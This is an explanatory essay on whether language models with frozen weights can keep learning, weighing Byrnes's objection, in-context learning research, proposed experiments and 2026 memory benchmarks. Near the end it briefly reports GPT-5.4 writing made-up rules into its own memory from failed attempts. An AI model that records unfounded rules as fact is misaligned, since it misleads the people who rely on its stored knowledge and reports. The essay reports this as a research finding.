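With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the slope is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. The step raises w to 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer gives the two pairs scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, then computes the same prediction as 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The network's own weights have not changed, and the learned weight of 2 is not stored anywhere, because the layer computes the prediction directly from the examples.

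Taking a single step of a fixed size is a crude way to learn. It gives the right answer here because 0.2 happens to be the ideal step size for these inputs. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same layer would predict 12 instead of 6 for an input of 3.

More layers allow more steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer predicts 3 for the input of 3. It also replaces the answers in the context, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The second layer uses these errors to add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5. A third layer raises it to 5.25. Ordinary gradient descent would produce the same predictions by changing w.

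Gradient descent also finds these solutions in practice, at least on small problems. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random problems of this kind, each with ten examples. The trained weights closely matched their construction, apart from scale. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer's performance worsened just as that of a fixed-size gradient step does. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it that also transforms the inputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for one layer of linear attention and data of this kind, the best possible weights carry out one gradient step.

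It is unclear how well this describes real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models learn from their context by similar mechanisms, but they studied small transformers on simple problems and expect their account to explain only part of this learning. The match was also less close with softmax, which standard models use. Another leading explanation is that attention finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The two mechanisms may work together. In one experiment, a two-layer network received inputs and answers as separate tokens, as they would be in text. The first layer apparently learned to copy each answer next to its input, and the second took a gradient step.

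### A frozen model that can run any program

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a frozen language model can in principle do far more than take a few gradient steps. The proof uses a universal Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. With enough time and tape, it can run any program that any other computer can run. A language model that always gives the same output for the same text, and can only read texts of limited length, isn't this powerful by itself. Schuurmans therefore gave one an external memory to serve as the tape, and ran it in a loop:

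1. The harness takes the next prompt from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model reads the prompt and outputs a short line that specifies which symbol to write, which way to move along the tape and which prompt comes next.
3. A simple text-matching program carries out these instructions in memory, and the loop starts again.

The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the tape shows a 0, the model has to leave it as 0, move right and switch to state B. One state does the same thing for either symbol, so there are 29 cases to check. Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, gave the right output in all 29. Every computation on this machine is a sequence of these cases, so the model and its memory can together run any program. Schuurmans kept the rest of the harness too simple to do this on its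 own.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model does not need the separate memory if it can generate text indefinitely, because the growing text serves as the tape.

Gradient descent is also a program, so a frozen language model with enough memory could train a second network, store its weights in that memory, and use it to answer questions. Fixed weights alone therefore don't prove that a system can't learn something.

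This possibility is weak evidence of what actual models will do, though. Schuurmans wrote the program, and the model only followed it one small step at a time, which didn't require any understanding of the program's purpose. Even this took careful engineering. Some other language models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

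Training a network in this way would also take at least a trillion times as much computation as training it directly. Each step of the simulated machine requires a forward pass through 540 billion weights, which takes about a trillion arithmetic operations.

To be useful, a frozen model needs an efficient learning procedure that it applies without a programmer's help, and developers have to rely on training to produce one. Duan and colleagues' slot-machine experiments show that training can fail to find a better procedure even when the network has the capacity to implement it.

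### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that training will never produce a procedure good enough for "real" continual learning. By this he means building new concepts on top of one another over a long period, as a person does when mastering an unfamiliar field, or as a sealed-off society of experts could do for a century. He accepts that a model can imitate a few weight updates in its context, citing von Oswald and colleagues, but he doesn't think it can go much further.

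Byrnes imagines a network trained to imitate a record of a Deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout. The Deep Q-network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. The imitator then plays on its own with its weights frozen. If the Deep Q-network kept training for another ten million moves, it might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes thinks the imitator wouldn't discover them, even if its context had room for all ten million moves.

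Byrnes argues that the imitator would have to reproduce, using only its activations (the temporary numbers inside a forward pass), what the Deep Q-network does by changing its weights millions of times. Each change builds on the ones before, and he thinks the only practical way to find out where they lead is to carry them out. But someone who does that is running the original learning algorithm and no longer needs the imitator. The imitator has learned how its teacher behaves at various stages, but that doesn't make it the same kind of learner. He also applies the argument to models trained by reinforcement learning.

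In his other thought experiment, developers train a model on data from which they have removed everything related to linear algebra, so that the whole science is new to it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

The difficulty, Byrnes argues, is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A person spends weeks on the early chapters, which changes their brain so that they can understand the later ones. A model with fixed weights has to work through the whole chain of concepts again for every token, within the limited number of layers in one forward pass. He thinks letting the model write notes doesn't help, because the notes only add to the material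 it has to understand. If a student could send her notes back to herself before she started the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material.

Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes finds indirect support in the large sums that AI companies spend on training data, and in reports that models do worse on unusual private software with many interdependent parts. But both have other explanations. Training data would be valuable even if models learned well from context, because users would otherwise have to supply large amounts of background material with every request. People also struggle with unfamiliar software at first, so the comparison depends on how quickly people and models improve.

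### Algorithm distillation

The most obvious counterexample to Byrnes's argument about imitation is algorithm distillation, a method that Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind described in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded reinforcement learning algorithms as they learned thousands of separate tasks, from their first poor attempts to near-perfect performance. They then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history before it. Because the recorded actions get better over time, the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the actions well.

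In one task, Dark Room, the player has to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It knows its own position and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Another task hides both a key and a door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. A third takes place in a three-dimensional maze that the player sees as an image.

With its weights frozen, the transformer improved by trial and error on new versions of all these tasks. It needed fewer attempts than the algorithms it had learned from, though those algorithms ended up performing slightly better. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to improve in most cases, so the recordings of learning mattered. The method also needed a context long enough to hold two to four rounds of play to learn a nearly optimal procedure.

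Byrnes thinks results of this kind are misleading because they don't distinguish between learning a solution from a teacher and learning how to learn. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent, then beats it in two. They win sooner because they have learned the opponent's weak point, not because they have become a faster learner. Similarly, the transformer in Dark Room might have learned to search the grid and then return to wherever it last got a reward. That strategy would solve every version of the task but wouldn't help much with anything else.

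The small amount of information left to learn supports this doubt. To solve a new Dark Room, the player only has to find out which of 81 squares contains the goal, about 6 bits of information. Finding both a key and a door takes about 13 bits. The transformer already learned everything else about the task in training.

A test with slot machines is better evidence for the claim made by Laskin and colleagues. The reward was under odd-numbered machines 95% of the time in the training games, and under even-numbered ones equally often in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the method it had learned from, and better than a network trained by the RL² method. So it had learned more than where rewards usually are. But the recordings it learned from still contained the strategy it needed, which was to try the machines and favour the best.

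Byrnes proposes a more demanding test, which is to stop the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best performance and see whether the imitator goes on to exceed anything it was shown. He reports finding no such result in the papers of this kind that he read. One of his readers pointed to later systems that train on many randomly generated tasks and can adapt to quite different ones. But the reader conceded that one graph did not show a student surpassing its teacher, and that another system failed to beat good conventional agents trained on each task separately. Algorithm distillation therefore shows that a network can learn to improve by imitating a teacher's improvement, but not that it can surpass the teacher.

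### Replies about notes, databases and snapshots

Several of Byrnes's readers answered that he underestimates what a model can do by writing. In a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If each layer performs one step, a model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps that depend on one another. But each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model that writes a million tokens can therefore go through 100 million layers in sequence, so the number of steps is no longer the obstacle.

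The amount of information each step passes on may still be a limit, because each token brings at most about 17 bits back to the first layer. Later layers can also read the intermediate results that the model has stored for earlier tokens, but only those produced by the layers below them. A new forward pass has therefore gone through most of its layers before it can use an idea from a late layer. A weight update doesn't have this restriction, because it can change every layer at once.

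One reader argued that a model could overcome this by learning to write explanations suited to itself. After working out what a matrix is, it could write a short description that its early layers could easily interpret, then use it to work out the next concept. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would reward models that did this well. The reader admitted that current models are bad at it and such training might be inefficient. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors understandable in one forward pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

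Another proposal was to give the network a much larger internal state, so that it wouldn't have to store everything in tokens. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion changing signals could in principle imitate a network with a billion changing weights, as Cotter and Conwell's theorem suggests. But he doubts training would ever find such a solution, and expects it would take vastly more computation than changing the weights directly.

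Another reader asked about databases. An agent with fixed weights could record a user's favourite colour in a database and look it up whenever it matters. Byrnes says this isn't what he means by real continual learning, but he doesn't mind what other people call it. The example shows that a system with fixed weights can gain facts. It doesn't answer the objection about new concepts, because the agent already knows what colours and preferences are.

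A model may also learn less from searching a database than from having the whole text in its context. One reader found that Claude seemed to learn a book as well as a person would when the whole book was pasted into its context. When it looked up passages as needed, it seemed more like someone who owned the book but hadn't read it. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that tests with a database may underestimate what a model can learn from its context.

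*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the opposite side of the debate, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes". This is a weaker claim than the one Byrnes attacks. Most jobs don't require inventing a new field like linear algebra, so a memory that preserves facts, preferences and working methods could be enough for them, even if Byrnes is right about new sciences. The essay also outlines how reinforcement learning could train models to use such memories, but nobody had tested the proposal when the essay appeared.

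According to the reply about snapshots, continual learning may not be the real issue. At any moment, a network that keeps learning has one set of weights. If it has mastered linear algebra by Friday, a network running on a copy of the weights saved that evening will have mastered it too, even after a year without updates. Freezing the weights therefore can't prevent a model from understanding something. If today's frozen models lack real understanding, then either their training is at fault or the networks can't acquire it at all, and in the second case unfreezing them would not help.

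Byrnes can accept this, because his objection is about what happens after Friday. The saved copy understands linear algebra but, if he is right, can't go on to master a subject that builds on it. The reply does show that a critic should distinguish the complaint that frozen models understand too little now from the complaint that they can't add to what they understand.

### The premise that carries the disagreement

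Byrnes is probably right that activations in one forward pass can't stand in for millions of weight updates, and his readers mostly accept this, but a frozen model may not need to reproduce those updates. A Deep Q-network starts from random weights and has to discover even what the objects on the screen are, whereas a pretrained model already knows a great deal and so may need far less new information to reach the same level of skill. A model can also be trained to learn without imitating another learner. Wang and colleagues trained their agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for what it won over a whole game, including what it gained by experimenting early on.

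The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the textbook premise that a model can't build further concepts on a new one from its context. If this is true, a longer context window and better notes would let a frozen model collect more facts but not master a new field. If it is false, the model could write down each concept as it worked it out and move on to the next.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a frozen model can learn new concepts. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on news about natural disasters, an unchanged model given the right article slightly outscored every retrained version. But a report about a flood uses concepts the model already has. Success at ordinary office or programming tasks wouldn't settle the question either, if Byrnes is right that much of it comes from recombining what the model already knows. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code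 could do many day-long programming tasks without learning anything new.

The linear algebra experiment would be a direct test, but it would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered data. Researchers could run a cheaper version by writing a textbook on an invented subject, in which each chapter depends on the previous ones. They would then compare a frozen model that has the book and its own notes with a copy whose weights they train on the same material. If the frozen model matched the trained copy for the first two chapters and then did worse, Byrnes's premise would look right, and the chapter where the gap appeared would show how much new theory a model can handle in its context.

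How much this matters for a job depends on how many layers of new concepts the job requires. One of Byrnes's readers argued that even AI research currently needs few, because its basic ideas are well developed and there is still plenty to do with them. A new employee in an accounts department mainly has to learn which clients pay late and how the firm likes its reports, and a frozen model could write all of that down using concepts it already has. The case for changing the weights is much stronger for founding a new branch of mathematics, which requires a long chain of new concepts.

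## What would count as progress, and as evidence of it

If a frozen model could run an accounts department but could never found a new branch of mathematics, people would still disagree about whether it was progress toward general intelligence, because they use "progress" in different senses. They would also disagree about which results should change their minds, unless they had agreed on that before testing.

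### Four senses of progress

Someone who is writing a book can make progress in several ways:

- by completing a chapter that will appear in the book
- by writing a rough draft that later drafts grow out of, even if none of its sentences survive
- by buying software that speeds up the writing
- by raising the number of chapters the editor has accepted, which is a fair measure of how close the book is to completion

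A technology can count as progress toward general intelligence by being part of a generally intelligent system, a starting point for one, or a tool for building one, or by scoring better on a valid measure of how close we are. Page count would be a poor measure of progress on a book, because the writer could raise it by padding.

Frozen networks could help build a general intelligence without being part of it. For example, they might write and test the code for a new kind of learner, which starts from random weights and never stops changing them. That learner might exist years earlier because of their help. A critic who denies that frozen networks are progress in any sense therefore has to argue that they don't even speed up research.

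Philosophers of science similarly distinguish what constitutes progress from what merely promotes it. Dellsén defines promotion in *Promoting Scientific Progress* as roughly an increase in expected progress. If coding assistants raise a laboratory's chance of building a continual learner within ten years from 20% to 30%, they have promoted progress, even if the laboratory doesn't succeed in that time. Bakshi (2025) argues in *On Scientific Progress* that this distinction is the source of a problem shared by all existing accounts of progress. But the distinction is easier to apply to a machine than to science as a whole, because engineers can check what the finished machine contains.

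Being a useful research tool is a weak standard for progress toward AGI. Dellsén notes that nearly anything can promote progress, and by this standard a cheaper power station also brings AGI closer. Showing that frozen models speed up research therefore does little to show that general intelligence will resemble them.

### Sutton and Patel on starting points

Sutton and Patel disagree mainly about whether language models are a useful starting point for a system that learns from experience. In their interview, Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable first guesses that experience can improve. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so a language model's guesses can't be prior knowledge without ground truth.

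This is a reason not to call the guesses knowledge, but they can still be useful. Once developers add a goal, such as passing a program's tests, some guesses are right and others wrong, whatever the network originally learned to predict. In reflections that Dwarkesh Podcast published afterwards, Patel compares the objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people will drink it cold. The experiments on reinforcement learning support Patel, because pretraining often produces the first successes that a network needs to learn from practice.

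The historical argument behind Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is harder to dismiss. Sutton speculates that researchers who start from human knowledge become psychologically locked into it. If he is right, language models could be a workable starting point and still delay general intelligence by drawing people and money away from better methods.

DeepMind's Go programs can support both views. AlphaZero learned from scratch, so AlphaGo wasn't literally its starting point. But AlphaZero kept AlphaGo's combination of neural networks with a search through possible moves, so the earlier program did contribute to the design. Patel expects something similar with language models. If they reach AGI first, he thinks the successors they build will "almost certainly" follow Sutton's vision. Language models would then have contributed by building those successors, even if the successors kept no part of them.

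Sutton and Patel also differ on how to measure closeness to general intelligence. Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language a "small veneer". Patel wants to explain why humans can make semiconductors when no other animal can. A system that solves hard mathematical problems but doesn't learn from its own experience is still far from general intelligence by Sutton's measure, but much nearer by Patel's.

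### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Critics have an old reason to distrust rising scores, the "first-step fallacy." The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, coined the term for treating early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed. Translation researchers had solved many problems quickly, but the few that remained were the hard ones.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him describing the belief that researchers are "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell cites later "first step" claims about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its question-answering system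 Watson, and a similar one about GPT-3.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short online essay, makes the same point about Mount Everest. A climber who reaches the top has made progress toward the moon if the obvious measure, distance, is used. But the climb covers less than 9 of about 384,000 kilometres, and there is nothing higher to climb. The essay also warns against the opposite mistake of working directly on the real problem and failing, when work on neighbouring problems would have made it manageable.

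In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) asked how Dreyfus measured progress and how much of it would refute his claim that the field had stagnated. Papert argued that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is. He also objected to treating whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could play it to some degree. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do.

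Papert was right about chess, since computers went on to beat the best human players. But those programs could do little else, so Dreyfus was arguably right that better chess was not a step towards general intelligence.

The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, and concludes that language models have made no progress on any of them. Papert's objection to yes-or-no questions applies here too. If only a complete solution counts, a model that keeps a new skill for a month scores the same as one that loses it within an hour.

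The fallacy doesn't show that any particular first step leads nowhere. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. But it was a step towards the moon, because a rocket carries everything it needs to produce thrust and so works where there is no air. Height was a poor way to compare the rocket with a tree as a route to the moon. An engineer would have asked whether the same mechanism could cover the rest of the distance.

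For frozen networks, the test is whether carried state can keep supporting new learning as a job gets longer and its concepts get harder. Better scores on short tasks are only indirect evidence. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. That is a good reason to expect the next model to be better, but a trend can end without warning, as it did when processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s after rising for decades.

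Critics also have to do more than point to past disappointments. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus faulted another sceptic for doing only that, and said his own book had given reasons to expect failures exactly where they occurred. By this standard, Byrnes has a better case than most critics of frozen networks, because he explains why he expects the networks to fail at long chains of new concepts.

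### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about an agent that stays in the same job for months.

| | If fixed weights are a ceiling | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from practice | They level off early | They continue, and grow with better models and memory |
| New concepts | The agent can't build later ones on earlier ones | Recording one concept makes the next easier |
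| Changing the weights | This is the only thing that helps after gains level off | This adds little to good notes |

"Early" needs a definition. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) models learning in weights and in external memory with power laws, so each further improvement takes much more experience than the last. For example, an agent's error rate might halve with every tenfold increase in practice, from 40% after one job to 20% after ten, 10% after a hundred and 5% after a thousand. On a chart with linear axes, this looks like a plateau after the first few dozen jobs, although the agent never stops improving. A fairer sign of a ceiling would be if the frozen agent stopped improving while a copy with changing weights continued to improve.

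An agent may also need both external memory and changes to its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* estimates that the memory an agent needs grows roughly as E^ν, where E is the amount of experience. The exponent ν is about 1 for unrelated facts and lower when experiences share rules or skills. If ν is 0.5, a hundred times as much experience takes only ten times the memory. Training compresses shared patterns into the weights automatically, whereas an agent that keeps notes has to find the patterns and write them down itself. The paper therefore suggests keeping fast-changing experience in external memory and moving stable, frequently used experience into the weights. If that is right, an agent that relies on notes should do well at remembering a list of client preferences and worse at a skill learned from thousands of similar cases.

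### A matched experiment

To separate these predictions, researchers could expand the invented-textbook test of Byrnes's premise into a fuller experiment:

1. Invent a subject or a set of company procedures, in stages that each depend on the previous ones.
2. Make four copies of a model. One keeps notes, one updates its weights, one does both, and one does neither.
3. Give every copy the same stages in the same order, with the same budget of computation.
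4. After each stage, test every copy on all the stages, including those it hasn't reached.
5. At the end, delete the notes and restore the original weights, to check that the gains disappear.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from UC Berkeley and other institutions, comes close to this design. It compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, under a fixed computing budget for each stage, and finds that the best method depends on how the world changes. One of its measures, forward transfer, tests whether learning builds on itself:

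FWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σ (R_(k−1),k − R_0,k)

The sum runs from k = 2 to K, the number of stages. R_(k−1),k is the model's accuracy on stage k just before it studies that stage, and R_0,k is its accuracy on that stage before it has learned anything. Suppose there are three stages, and a model starts at 20% on the second and 10% on the third. If it reaches 30% on the second after studying the first, and 40% on the third after studying the second, its forward transfer is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 percentage points. If fixed weights limit what a model can learn, the copy with notes should score near zero on stages that depend on several new concepts, and the copy with changing weights should do better.

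The Berkeley study is only a rough match. In its test on changed Wikipedia facts, some methods received 500 questions with answers, while others received about 528 full articles. The model also ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode, which may have made it worse at using notes.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for comparing the two methods fairly: a precisely defined task, equal resources, and a score that is comparable across both methods. They had models learn invented languages, made of strings of symbols that follow set grammars, and checked whether each model gave correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, but the two methods did equally well on different languages.

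Ghosh and colleagues could equalise the data but not the compute. Training uses a lot of compute once, whereas examples in the context window use some every time the model reads them. So notes may take less compute for a procedure an agent uses ten times, and changed weights may take less for one it uses ten million times. The study's grammars also test whether a model can pick up patterns, which is easier than understanding a science.

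The copy that both learns in context and changes its weights matters because the two methods can help each other. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on information designed to be separate from what they had learned in pretraining. Finetuning helped a model generalise better when its training data included inferences it had made in context. If the combined copy clearly does better than the others, neither side's account is complete.

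"The same experience" is also hard to arrange for agents that act, because a copy that makes a different choice sees different results. Researchers can give every copy the same recording, but then none of them can run its own experiments. If the copies act freely instead, a better result may come from better exploration. Testing both ways would show how much the choice matters.

### A society sealed off for a century

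Byrnes's most ambitious test is a thought experiment about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes imagines sealing such a society off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. He expects that human geniuses would emerge with new fields of science and new schools of philosophy, but predicts that frozen language models would not, however long their context windows. He allows that future models might reproduce what such a society does in its first minute.

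The test suits his objection because the models get no textbooks, users or new training data from outside. They would have to produce every new concept themselves and then build on it.

A test of what frozen models can learn would have to forbid them from writing a training program and running it on new networks. Otherwise, they might end the century with a learner whose weights do change. Byrnes would credit the learning to the training program. The frozen models would have been a tool for building a general intelligence without being one.

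A thousand models that each wrote 50 tokens a second would produce about 160 trillion tokens in a century. A model with a context window of a million tokens could read only about one part in 160 million of that at a time. The society would therefore depend on summaries and libraries, as human societies do, and Byrnes's objection to notes would apply to those too.

A smaller version of the experiment could use a model trained on data from 1900. In Patel's summary of Sutton's position, such a model could not come up with relativity. Researchers could freeze the model, let many copies work together on the physics of the time, and compare them with a group whose weights are still updated by training on its own results. Physicists already know what the models should find, which makes the results easier to judge. If both groups failed, the most likely explanation would be that too little text survives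 from before 1900 to train a capable model. If only the frozen group failed, Byrnes's case would be much stronger.

### What could mislead the testers

Hidden prior knowledge could make a frozen model look like a better learner than it is. Sutton complained to Patel that nobody really knows what language models have already absorbed, which makes them poor subjects for science. An agent that seems to work out a firm's accounting rules may be recalling similar rules from a textbook. Using invented material reduces this risk, and testing the copy that neither keeps notes nor trains shows how much the model could do from the start. Mitchell adds that models can pass tests by exploiting accidental patterns, so a benchmark may not measure the skill it is named after.

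A weak harness has the opposite effect. If the software fails to retrieve the right note, the agent's performance will level off even if the model could have used that note well. This is evidence against one combination of model and software, and a better harness might reverse the result. Poor training can also put weight updates at a disadvantage. Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes through the training examples, and they criticise earlier comparisons for making only one. Results can therefore conflict even when every group reports its own accurately. For example, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which external memory beat weight updates.

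The kind of feedback matters too. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, distinguishes between learning from experience and learning from instruction. If a supervisor writes out the correct procedure after every mistake, the agent can improve just by following it. The study also criticises earlier work for reporting success on single trials, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

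Both sides can also decide which tests count after seeing the results. Defenders can publicise whichever benchmark scores rose, while critics can decide, each time a model passes a test, that the task never required real learning. Papert accused Dreyfus of something similar when he said that Dreyfus took technical problems researchers had reported with particular programs and declared them obstacles for all programs. Both sides can guard against this by writing down in advance what they expect and how confident they are.

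### How far one result should move opinion

Written predictions make it possible to calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that fixed weights are a ceiling and that they are not. A frozen agent then spends three months learning an invented job and is still improving at the end. This person had given that result a probability of 0.1 if there is a ceiling and 0.6 if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a ceiling is now

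(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. The table shows how other results would change the same starting belief.

| Result | Its probability if there is a ceiling | Its probability if there is none | Belief in a ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps improving | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The agent levels off | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
| The agent keeps improving, but may have known the material already | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
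| The agent keeps improving at a job that requires only new facts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |

With these numbers, success should change opinion more than failure does, because a weak harness could explain the failure. Success is much less informative if the network may already have had the relevant knowledge. The last row assumes the ceiling Byrnes describes, which applies to new concepts but not to new facts. Both views then predict the same result, so opinion shouldn't change at all.

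A second success with the same probabilities would lower the 14% to about 3% if the two tests were independent. But two tests that used the same model and similar material would probably share flaws, in which case the second should count for much less.

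## Tests of whether frozen models improve with practice

Tests of leading models in 2026 cover part of this matched experiment. Researchers give a frozen model a series of related tasks, or repeated attempts at one task, and check whether it does better with experience. The main tests don't include a copy whose weights change, so they can show whether frozen models learn from practice but not whether changing the weights would work better.

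### Gain over a copy without memory

An agent's scores can rise during a test just because the later tasks are easier, and a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running every system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare gains across different kinds of work, they divide by the room for improvement:

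normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with and r_without are the average rewards per problem with and without earlier experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. The score is 0% if experience doesn't help the system and 100% if it raises the average reward to r_max.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work: fixing software faults, mapping radio transmitters, predicting how long patients with a fictional disease will survive, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. In each, the problems share a hidden structure that the model can't have learned in training, such as a poker opponent who never folds. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience ought to help.

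In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns the fraction of those queries left unused. The designers made the database confusing on purpose. Prices are in a column called "prc", in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such details may need one query instead of three. After question 20, the designers change the database. For example, they put updated electronics prices in a new column and leave the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its memory will use outdated prices.

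Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, did best on this task with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average reward was 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, so its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205)/(1 − 0.205), or about 44%. Gain can also come from failures in the run without memory. When Sonnet 4.6 kept everything in its context window, much of its gain on the database came from the copy without memory often scoring zero.

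Across all six kinds of work, that simple approach had the highest gain, 25.4%. Its gain was largest in forecasting sales, at about 71%. It gained between 23% and 25% in each of querying the database, mapping transmitters and fixing software faults, about 7% in predicting survival, and about 3% in poker.

### Whether dedicated memory systems help

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems. The fairest check compares kinds of memory with the same model, and they did this most fully with GPT-5.4.

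| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context window | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18 |
| Codex, which compacts long conversations | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $63 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14 |

Full context clearly beat ACE and the notepad but only tied with Mem0, and the scores for both full context and Mem0 have wide margins of error. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different scores, with Mem0 ahead of full context by 22.4% to 18.9%. A safer conclusion is that elaborate memory systems had no reliable advantage on sequences short enough to fit mostly in context.

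In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, the newest of which used Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do. Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so nobody yet knows whether a person would gain 30% or 90%.

The benchmark favours memory because every task has something reusable in it. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varied this condition in tests of coding, research and language reasoning. It used controlled streams of tasks, in which earlier solutions, evidence or procedures were sure to be useful later, and "naive" streams without that guarantee. The controlled streams showed which memory designs picked up new material well, but the naive streams hardly distinguished between them. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes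 made agents worse. Real jobs probably fall between these extremes, since an accounts clerk sees the same clients every month but also gets requests unlike any before.

*ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, reports a more positive result. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, though the improvement varied widely between models and fields.

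### How remembered experience can do harm

In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it had no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The notes may have hurt because the opponents change during the task. A note that an opponent calls every bet helps against that player but misleads the model against one who plays differently. With the full record in its context, the model did slightly better than without memory.

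Asawa and colleagues found that systems often clung to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. An agent could also change its beliefs too readily. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945, decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, and cut its forecast to about 228 every year. When its next score was 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few and forecast growth from 321 to 580. The score covers 75 forecasts, so a change of 0.009 is very weak evidence about one bed frame.

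In the earlier example of a drifting quantity, keeping outdated beliefs corresponds to adjusting the estimate too little after each new measurement, and the sales agent's error corresponds to adjusting it too much. A simple program can consistently apply a good rule for how much to adjust, but a language model has to estimate each time how much to rely on its memory, and these models did this badly.

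Agents can also store rules that were never true. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a run of 200 tasks in which researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failures as well as its successes, expecting it to delete bad advice. Instead, the model turned patterns from the failed attempts into new rules. Its final memory held five entries, two of which were versions of the same made-up rule.

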